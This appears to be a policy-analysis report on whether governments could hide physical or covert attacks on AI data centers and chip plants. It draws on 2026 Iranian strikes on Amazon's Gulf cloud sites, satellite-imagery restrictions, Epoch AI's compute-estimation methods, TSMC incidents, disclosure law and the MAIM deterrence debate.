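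An EU spokesperson told Williams that member states agree to such measures unanimously, but would not say whether the delay in the Mediterranean was related to American ships there. A week after Bellingcat's report, the EU confirmed that it was restricting some images but would not name the areas, saying it normally keeps such measures private.

A day's delay does limited harm. On 10 September, AFP obtained a Copernicus image taken the day before, showing likely oil slicks where American forces had sunk two Iranian tankers (*L'Orient Today*, "Likely oil slicks in Strait of Hormuz after US tanker strikes", 2026). But the episode showed that one government can persuade others to slow down even a public program that advertises free and open data, and that some delays can last for months before anyone reports them.

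### What one government can hide, and what two could

On its own, Washington could cut off the sharp, frequent images that outsiders relied on most. This made events harder to notice and early claims harder to check. But Washington could not keep the damage to its bases secret, because Iran had images of the damage and wanted to publicize it. NEWSru.co.il quoted Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US government's Office of Space Commerce, as saying that China could easily supply images of the same areas.

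That objection would be much weaker if the United States and China both wanted silence. The United States could ask its companies to withhold images, as it did in April, and China could presumably restrain its own. Neither would then publish images to embarrass the other, and the remaining sharp images would come mostly from companies in Europe and elsewhere in Asia. The two governments could also ask those companies' governments to help, but with each request more people would know there was something to hide.

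Timing would be harder to manage. Planet announced its first delay six days after the war began, and the EU took fifty days to act on the American request. A government planning an attack could arrange a hold in advance, but asking would warn the companies that something was about to happen. The victim would have only a few hours to arrange one before the first pictures reached customers. A new gap in the imagery of a quiet industrial area would also attract investigators, much as the late images of Hebron did.

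Even a successful hold would only delay discovery, because the companies keep the pictures and may eventually release them. But a delay might be enough, since the danger of Syrian retaliation in 2007 seems to have faded within weeks and Planet's April hold lasted longer than that. Rivals may find such delays harder to arrange as European governments buy more of their own satellite capacity and independent groups carry out plans to launch satellites for journalists and aid workers from 2028.

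## Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in 2026

Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf at the start of March 2026. Banks, delivery apps and software companies that rented computers there began losing service within minutes, so people could notice the attack without satellite images. Iran attacked Amazon sites in Bahrain again in April and July. By July those sites had been offline for months, so another strike could not cause an outage. Outsiders learned of the damage from Iran's announcements and satellite images.

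Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into regions, such as Bahrain or the UAE. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centers. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that a region's zones lie within 100 kilometers of each other but far enough apart that one accident should not disable two. Reports of the attacks give different totals partly because some count zones, some count buildings and some count strikes.

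### From "objects" to drones

The first failure began in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday 1 March. Snowflake's *AWS* (2026), an incident log kept by the American database company, dates the start to 12:25 UTC, and by 13:33 Snowflake had told its customers it was investigating. AWS at first reported a power problem in a single zone. Later that day it said that "objects" had struck the data center and caused sparks and a fire, and that the fire department had cut power to the building and its generators, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026).

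About 60 AWS services were down in the region. According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, Amazon did not confirm that Iran was responsible and referred reporters to its public status page, where AWS reports faults. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets around Dubai that day, so readers could easily guess what the objects were.

Errors next began in Bahrain at 8:56 a.m. on 2 March (9:56 p.m. on 1 March Pacific time), according to another customer's log, Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Later that day Kong's notice to its software users, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), reported "significant physical infrastructure damage" in the UAE and Bahrain, but AWS had still not mentioned drones.

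That night, less than 40 hours after the first failure, AWS said "for the first time" that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A third drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS listed structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

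Satellite images revealed less damage than Amazon's own statement did. The analytics company SynMax compared images with a resolution of three meters from 1 and 2 March, and reported in *Ground Truth* (2026) a visible change in the roof of one AWS building in the UAE. It found no change at the other data centers it checked in the two countries. SynMax checked the sites only because it had heard about an incident.

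The pictures do help with a smaller dispute over when the UAE strikes happened. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, puts them before sunrise on 1 March. That is probably a misreading of AWS's time stamp, which was 4:30 a.m. Pacific time. If drones had wrecked the roof before sunrise, a daylight picture from 1 March should already have shown the damage.

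Iran's account came from Fars, an Iranian news agency, which said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS declined to comment on this. Iran could have aimed a drone at the site and missed, but AWS had not described a deliberate attack, and outsiders could not check what Iran intended.

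On 4 March, AWS moved its updates from the public page to private dashboards for affected customers. The public knows this because Red Hat, a software company and one of those customers, repeated the notice on its own status page, *AWS Outage* (2026).

### A fire at an unnamed company

Around 23 March Alkira noticed a second zone failing in Bahrain. Amazon said in an undated statement that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region, but didn't mention a strike. According to DigiBanglaTech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the company confirmed a disruption there in the last week of March. The public record doesn't show whether Iran hit another building or damage from the beginning of the month eventually made the equipment fail.

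At the end of March Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that carried out most of these attacks, threatened American technology companies by name. On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry said civil defense crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company", which it did not name, and blamed the fire on "Iranian aggression". According to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

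The company's name came out within a day anyway, when a person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that runs AWS systems. On 2 April the Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an Amazon center in Bahrain, one of seven American and Israeli-linked targets on their list, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

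By the end of April, AWS expected repairs in both countries to take months and had suspended billing there (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026).

### Missiles against an idle site

The United States and Iran signed another truce on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. They called the strike retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. Bahrain, the United States and Amazon made no immediate comment, and nobody could verify the claim, according to Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

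The method that had worked so well in March was now useless, because AWS's status page already listed the whole Bahrain region as unavailable and would have looked the same whether the building was intact or flattened. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) found that the attack had no apparent effect on AWS's services, because customers had long since moved elsewhere.

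On 24 July the Guards announced that they had destroyed "the remnants" of the data center, which they had declared destroyed three days earlier. On 26 July *IMÁGENES satelitales revelan los daños causados por un ataque iraní* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, showed satellite images of damage at Zallaq and described damage at Askar, where Batelco runs a data center. The news agency Tasnim had published sharp images of both places that the Guards had supplied.

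Bloomberg then compared the Iranian pictures with free Sentinel-2 images, because the American companies were still limiting theirs. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* has the fullest account of the result. Amazon, Bahrain's National Communication Centre, the Pentagon and the American military command for the Middle East declined to comment, and Batelco did not reply.

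Adam Farrar, a Bloomberg analyst with a background in satellite intelligence, found evidence of damage at both sites, in places that matched the Iranian pictures. The apparent timing matched too. But he said the images did not show "the extent of the damage" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*).

Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 meters across, so a data center 200 meters long and 100 meters wide would cover about 200 of them. A large burn or a collapsed section of roof would change dozens of pixels, but a hole 10 meters across might change only one or two. An analyst can tell that something happened to the building and roughly where, but can't distinguish a scorched roof over working servers from a gutted hall. The analyst also can't date a strike precisely, because the satellites may pass only once every five days.

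This was still a useful check on Iran, similar to the Washington Post's earlier check of Iran's pictures of American bases. But it is better at catching invented damage than exaggerated damage, because someone could enlarge a real hole in a sharp picture and it would still match a blurry one.

### Claims and confirmed hits

ACLED, an organization that records armed conflicts, dates the strikes at Askar to 18 and 21 July and the one at Zallaq to 24 July, according to ICT Business. Clubic reports another strike on Zallaq two days earlier, which would be 22 July. There were therefore three or four separate attacks that month. The Guards' announcements don't show which number is right, because they refer to "Amazon's data center" as a single target.

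| Date (local) | Site | How the public first learned | Iran's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS facilities in the UAE | Customers' outages | Public credit for attacking Amazon | AWS confirmed direct hits; SynMax saw roof damage at one |
| 2 March | An AWS facility in Bahrain | Customers' outages | A deliberate attack | AWS confirmed damage from a drone that landed nearby |
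| About 23 March | A second zone in Bahrain | A customer's outage | None tied to this date | Amazon blamed the conflict but identified no strike |
| 1 April | Batelco's headquarters in Bahrain | The interior ministry's report of a fire | An Amazon center hit | A source told the Financial Times that Amazon's operations were affected |
| 18 and 21 July | Askar, Bahrain | The Guards' announcement of 21 July | Amazon's central infrastructure destroyed | Sentinel-2 showed damage of unknown extent |
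| 24 July, perhaps also 22 July | Zallaq, Bahrain | The Guards' announcements | "The remnants" destroyed | Sentinel-2 showed damage of unknown extent |

Iranian announcements alone are poor evidence. On 2 April the Guards also claimed to have struck a Dubai data center belonging to Oracle, another American cloud company, but Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) noted that there was no independent assessment of the damage. The Amazon claims are more credible because each of the main ones had support from a source other than Iran.

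Reports from the autumn describe no further strike on Amazon. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counts no attacks on non-military infrastructure in the UAE between the June truce and 30 July, and the fighting between American and Iranian forces largely stopped around 24 July. In late October EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported new Iranian threats against companies and governments that help American AI firms, but no new attack on Amazon. It counted the strikes of March and April but left out those of July, which shows how little attention the July strikes received.

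### How much Iran destroyed

On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Most customers had moved their work out of Bahrain in time, but AWS had exhausted every option for recovering what the others left there. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes permanent losses in both Bahrain and the UAE.

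Iranian media went further in October, when ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* asserted that Iran had destroyed all three of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain. In support, it cited the Wall Street Journal as reporting that AWS had restored only five of more than 130 services in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain, which would leave over 96 percent out of action in each country.

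Even if those figures are right, they don't measure physical destruction. A storage service can be down because its servers burned, because the building has no safe power supply, or because AWS doesn't want to reinstall expensive machines within range of Iranian missiles. AWS said it couldn't restore the Bahrain region, but that doesn't mean every building there was destroyed. ABNA also reported that work on OpenAI's planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi had stopped completely. But EnterpriseAM found that construction of the Gulf's large AI projects had generally continued, and that the UAE was considering spreading that campus over more sites.

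The role of the July missiles is even less clear, and only Amazon and Batelco are likely to know it. AWS had lost the second Bahrain zone by April, so the July strikes can't have caused the outage. They may have destroyed equipment that engineers still hoped to recover data from, or hit halls that were already beyond repair.

The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including, according to Kahn, an AI model that it used for intelligence. By 9 March it was still not known whether the attacks had interrupted any of this work. The public learned within two days that drones had hit the buildings, but customers' outages did not show the military consequences, which would matter most to a rival.

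### An attacker who wanted credit

Iran had good reason to publicize these attacks. RUSI's analysts suggest that it wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt daily life, and send a message to companies that support the American military. They think Iran probably didn't know whether the buildings held any military data. If so, publicity was the main purpose, since a secret strike on a bank's servers would not have frightened investors.

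The war was also open, with Iran and the United States already attacking each other every day. In Carson's terms, the strikes therefore took place frontstage, and neither government could have limited the conflict by pretending they hadn't happened. Attribution took almost no work for the same reason. Drones were arriving from a known direction in March 2026, whereas in peacetime it would have been unclear who had set fire to a data center, or whether anyone had.

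The targets were commercial cloud sites serving thousands of outside customers, and nobody has identified them as places where a company trains its most advanced AI models. A cloud company can't hide an interruption from its customers, while a center that works mainly for its owner has fewer outside witnesses. The attacks therefore show how quickly physical damage at a cloud site becomes known when the attacker boasts about it, but not whether two rivals could conceal a strike on a training center.

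### If Iran had also kept quiet

Amazon and the governments hosting its data centers tried to say very little about the attacks. It is unclear how long they could have kept them secret if Iran had helped.

The cause of the March outage could probably have been hidden for a day or two, though the outage itself could not. Snowflake was still telling customers about a "power outage" more than 24 hours after the first strike, and a fire that led firefighters to cut the electricity would have been a believable story for one building. It would have been much less believable once zones failed in two countries within a day, since Amazon separates them to prevent that. AWS also had to urge its customers to leave the whole region, which would be unusual advice after an electrical fire. Kong's engineers had already publicly reported physical damage in both places, and anyone with access to SynMax's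 pictures could see the roof.

The April strike better shows how such a secret gets out. Bahrain named Iran as the attacker but did not name the company that was hit, and Amazon would not discuss the strike. It took only one person to tell a newspaper that the company was Amazon. Iran claimed the attack afterward, but Amazon's name would have come out anyway.

The July attack is the most favorable case for secrecy. Amazon, Batelco, Bahrain and the American military all said nothing or declined to comment, and no customer noticed anything. Bloomberg's reporters knew where to look because Iran had announced the attack and supplied the locations and the sharp pictures. Without Iran's disclosures, residents would still have heard explosions, and somebody might have found a dark patch in the free satellite images. But after two weeks of daily strikes on the Gulf, another damaged roof in Bahrain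 could easily have gone unexplained for weeks or months.

That success would have meant little, because the loss of a building is easiest to hide when it has already lost its customers. The September announcement of lost data would also have needed some explanation, and AWS had already blamed the war for the Bahrain outage.

Amazon and Bahrain may have stayed silent in July for reasons other than avoiding a confrontation with Iran. Amazon may have been protecting its staff, its customers' confidence or its chances of rebuilding. Bahrain had its reputation to consider, and fear of provoking Tehran is a less likely motive because, according to ACLED, Bahrain had itself attacked Iran earlier that month.

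## What outsiders can tell about AI data centers and chip plants

Customers' outages exposed the first strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers. At a site that trains AI models for a single company, outsiders have to rely instead on satellite images, public records and people willing to talk. Researchers already use these sources to measure the world's largest AI data centers, and their published methods show what kinds of damage they would notice. Chip plants are harder to monitor because most of what can go wrong happens inside a sealed building. The best public evidence of trouble at these plants has come from what the companies tell their investors.

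### From a rumor to a number of chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, maintains an open database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that the researchers usually find a site through a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, after the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana.

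Outsiders can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful of these, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Researchers can therefore estimate how much power a building's computers can use from an estimate of how much heat the building can remove.

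Investigators identify the type of cooler at a data center, count the units and measure the fans, which requires satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into a cooling capacity. One building at a Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates its capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard conversions.

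The coolers also remove heat from lights and power supplies, so Epoch divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get IT power, the power available to the computers. It then multiplies IT power by a second factor to get the power of the whole facility. Epoch uses 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

Outsiders can check these figures against permit applications. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have less.

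Epoch estimates computing capacity by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for server and network equipment. If the owner hasn't said which chips it uses, Epoch assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

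### One building in Texas

Epoch has six estimates of the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Some come from direct reports of power capacity, and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

Dividing 147 MW by 1.4 gives about 105 MW of IT power. For the whole site, Epoch AI gives 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. At that rate, one building would hold about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest and highest of the six power figures would give about 123,000 and 168,000. Using a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would raise each of these estimates by a sixth.

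Epoch's specification data suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its estimates have been much closer in practice. They were nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, and 77 to 118 percent of the reference value in the others. Epoch tuned the model partly on those reference values, however, which explains some of the agreement. In a footnote, Epoch more cautiously says that 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

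Errors of this size matter little when comparing the largest American and Chinese sites, but they matter more when looking for sabotage. An attack that disabled a tenth of a building's chips and left its coolers intact would not change the estimate.

### How much of the world's computing the database covers

Epoch's database covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites, and their share was 44 percent. The estimate for 6 November was 45 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 30 and 78 percent. The database has since grown to 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

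The capacity missing from Epoch's data isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and still covers the United States much better than anywhere else. Many data centers below 100 MW are missing only because nobody has added them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Outsiders may not know where chips are kept even when they know who owns them.

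### Checking companies against pictures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centers with statements by companies and local authorities. The study shows what can be learned from satellite images, but it is not an independent test of Epoch's method, because the imagery analyst who made the comparison had contributed to Epoch's database.

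The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was forecasting December 2026 for the first phase.

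The second site was Colossus in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its models. The study identified a third substation there in satellite images, and its size suggested that it would supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's plans. Photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 had already shown 35 gas turbines at the site. That count mattered only because people could compare it with the permits xAI had been offered, which covered 15. xAI removed some turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from that October shows 12.

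The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than what happens afterwards, because a finished data center looks much the same from month to month. It also concludes that analysts probably could not find even very large data centers without some idea of where to look. Epoch's discoveries in Mississippi are consistent with this, since the search began with a newspaper report that named the area.

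### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) is more optimistic about following a site once it is running. It uses satellite images to date each stage of work on a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. In June 2025 Epoch judged that the first building was operating, partly because some of its cooling fans had colored smears across them. A satellite camera typically records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan's blades appear in a slightly different position in each color.

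Epoch took longer to judge whether the fourth building was operating. In March 2026 it had cooling towers, but Epoch saw no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building. By 12 May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch counted the building as operating. A fifth followed in August. Epoch estimated that the second building would open around 22 December, based on a local government notice about a completion filing in September plus three months for installing servers.

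The three operating buildings have an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch thinks they contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Xataka also reports that Epoch checked its estimate of 286 MW for four buildings against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

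Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site. In IT power, which researchers can estimate from cooling equipment, Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946 MW. The difference between the two percentages comes from estimates of which chips are inside and how much computing they do per watt, neither of which satellites can see.

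The Horinger figure also depends on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding data center zone were occupied, and Epoch reduced its estimate accordingly. If every rack were full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei could therefore add or lose a quarter of its chips there without changing the roof.

### What a picture of a roof leaves out

Researchers disagree about whether images can show that a data center is for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of ways to check compliance with a treaty, considers it unlikely that they can, and adds that analysts may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch thinks dense cooling is a good clue. It excluded the northern part of the Horinger campus from its estimate because the buildings there had too little cooling for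 AI.

Epoch's clue seems good for ruling out an ordinary data center, but it can't rule out every alternative, since Bitcoin mines also pack power-hungry chips into large buildings. Even if a building contains AI chips, their purpose may be unclear. TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plan to train models on them. This information came from unnamed people familiar with the project. Satellite images could eventually show the building and its coolers, but not what the chips were doing.

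A failed training run would be even harder to detect. Epoch estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so a few days of low power use would not stand out. Power use might not drop at all, since engineers can restart training from a saved copy or use the chips for something else while they look for the fault. If a saboteur corrupted the model without stopping the run, the chips would give off as much heat as usual.

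*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers how inspectors could check what a country is doing with its chips. It proposes six main methods. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to these. The methods are meant for enforcing a treaty, but outsiders investigating a covert attack on a training run would face the same problem. The evidence would be in the company's logs and its employees' memories, and a journalist can reach only the employees.

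### Heat, small sites and tunnels

Thermal cameras may reduce one of these gaps, because they can show whether a finished building is warm. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, published a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. That resolution is about a hundred times finer than that of the satellite sensors behind NASA's fire map. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says such images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. The Federation's study lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research and notes that SatVu launched another satellite on 30 March 2026.

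If the company is right, thermal images might also show a data hall going cold after an attack that left its roof intact. But the company is describing a product it sells, and its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is too strong, because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. A cold hall also wouldn't prove there had been an attack, because its owner could be replacing the chips or waiting for a new transformer.

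Smaller sites are harder to find by any method. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers from AI, cite earlier research suggesting that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, an eighth of Horinger's estimated capacity. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous AI comes to need less computing, finding hidden sites will be the first part of an international agreement to fail.

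Some large buildings are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

An underground data center would be hidden from view, but it would still need electricity and a way to get rid of heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. It lists this under national intelligence operations, so a rival government would probably know about a buried data center before any journalist did. An attack on such a site would be easier to keep secret, because outsiders who had never heard of it would have no reason to look for damage there.

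### Unequal records

Outsiders know much more about American data centers than about Chinese ones. American local governments often post permits online, and utilities and grid operators announce large new customers. Tax agreements can name a developer and describe what it has promised to build. A company can't easily build without these documents, even if it dislikes the attention.

Epoch cites no permits in its summary of the evidence for Horinger, although it did use the local government's notice and Huawei's disclosures. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes another clue. The Federation's study describes satellite images as particularly useful for countries like China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE because there is less paperwork there. But it also says that images are most reliable when researchers can compare them with other sources, which is hardest in the countries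 where they must rely on images most.

The supply of images could also become unequal. Epoch buys high-resolution images from Vantor and Airbus, and Vantor already withholds some images of American and allied bases. If Vantor applied a similar rule to American data centers, researchers would still have the permits, but these describe what a company plans to build and would not reveal damage.

### Inside a chip plant

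An advanced chip plant is hard to hide during construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes detecting one by satellite as feasible with today's technology. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for leading AI chips is infeasible at present because of the size and complexity required. It would also need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces almost all of the world's most advanced processors, at sites anyone can find on a map.

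Chip plants build up each chip in many layers on silicon wafers, over months, in rooms with filtered air. A trace of the wrong chemical or a change in a machine's software can ruin thousands of wafers. Meanwhile, the building still draws power and its staff still come to work. Engineers find the fault when they test the wafers, sometimes weeks after it began. Two accidents at TSMC show how the public learns about such losses.

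A computer virus began spreading through TSMC's factories on the evening of 3 August 2018. The company confirmed this the next day, and on 5 August it said that 80 percent of the affected machines were working again. According to TSMC, staff had made a mistake while installing software on a new machine, and the virus spread when they connected it to the network. TSMC expected to lose about 3 percent of its revenue for the quarter, or roughly $250 million, and to make up the delayed shipments by the end of the year.

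In January 2019 TSMC found that too many wafers at one of its plants in southern Taiwan were defective. An unwanted polymer in a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to print circuits, had caused the defects. TSMC confirmed the problem in late January, and on 15 February it announced that it would scrap more wafers than it had first estimated, at a cost of about $550 million in revenue that quarter. But it lowered its revenue forecast by only about $300 million, because it had brought other production forward, so an analyst with only the sales figures would have seen just part of the loss.

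Satellite images played no role in either case. TSMC disclosed the damage both times and named the plant in 2019, but the public had to rely on the company's explanation of the cause. Nothing suggests that either explanation was false. If someone had introduced the virus or the polymer on purpose, though, TSMC's first announcements could have been much the same, because the company didn't yet know or preferred not to say. A company's disclosure can therefore establish two of the five stages, that an event happened and that it did damage, without establishing attribution.

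### What companies have to disclose

American disclosure rules are strictest about cyberattacks. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires a listed American company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the incident and its effect on the business but doesn't have to name the attacker.

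The rule lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days and then, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a final 60. The SEC itself would have to grant any delay beyond those 120 days. A separate and much older SEC rule bars companies from including classified information in their filings, with no time limit.

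The four-day deadline doesn't apply to a fire or a contaminated chemical. A company might have to report a large write-off promptly, or discuss the loss in its next regular report, but only if the loss is material. TSMC's $550 million loss was about 7.5 percent of its expected revenue for the quarter. The same loss would be about half a percent for a company with quarterly revenue of $100 billion, and its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors didn't need to know. Privately held AI companies don't have to publish such reports.

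TSMC's shares also trade in New York, but as a foreign company it is exempt from the four-day rule and mainly has to give the SEC the material information it publishes at home. Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring listed companies to announce within two days any event that materially affects shareholders' equity or the share price. The Taiwan Stock Exchange generally requires such announcements before trading opens on the next business day, and its list of reportable events includes disasters and serious cybersecurity incidents.

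Taiwan has no well-known equivalent of the Attorney General's 120-day procedure. But the act lets the regulator make different arrangements for regular financial reports in special circumstances, and a separate law forbids revealing information the government has classified on national security grounds. Either could limit what a company publishes about an attack.

Taiwanese companies must also publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the next. If the $550 million loss of 2019 had fallen in a single month, it would have removed more than a fifth of TSMC's usual monthly revenue, and analysts would have demanded an explanation. A loss a quarter of that size could have looked like an ordinary swing in orders.

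## Could rivals jointly conceal an attack on AI infrastructure?

Some attacks on an AI data center or chip plant would leave very little for outsiders to notice, so two governments could probably keep such an attack secret if both wanted to. Whether both would want to depends on the attack's purpose. The best-known account of why one government would attack another's AI project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

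### What MAIM proposes

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A government that alone had such AI might invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't trust it to hold back, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, each has a reason not to seek sole control of superintelligence.

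David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes how a government would escalate attacks on a rival's AI project. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. The attacker would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Governments would spy on each other's projects throughout. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out which methods work.

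In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and a small lead could quickly become decisive. They also write that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a government acts first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear program, rather than threatening to hit back after an attack.

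### What the critics say

Several critics agree that governments won't sit and watch a rival build superintelligence, but doubt that sabotage would lead to a stable standoff.

Governments would struggle to judge when to attack a rival's AI project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor indicators of how advanced a project is. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government that counts chips could miss a breakthrough like that, or mistakenly attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

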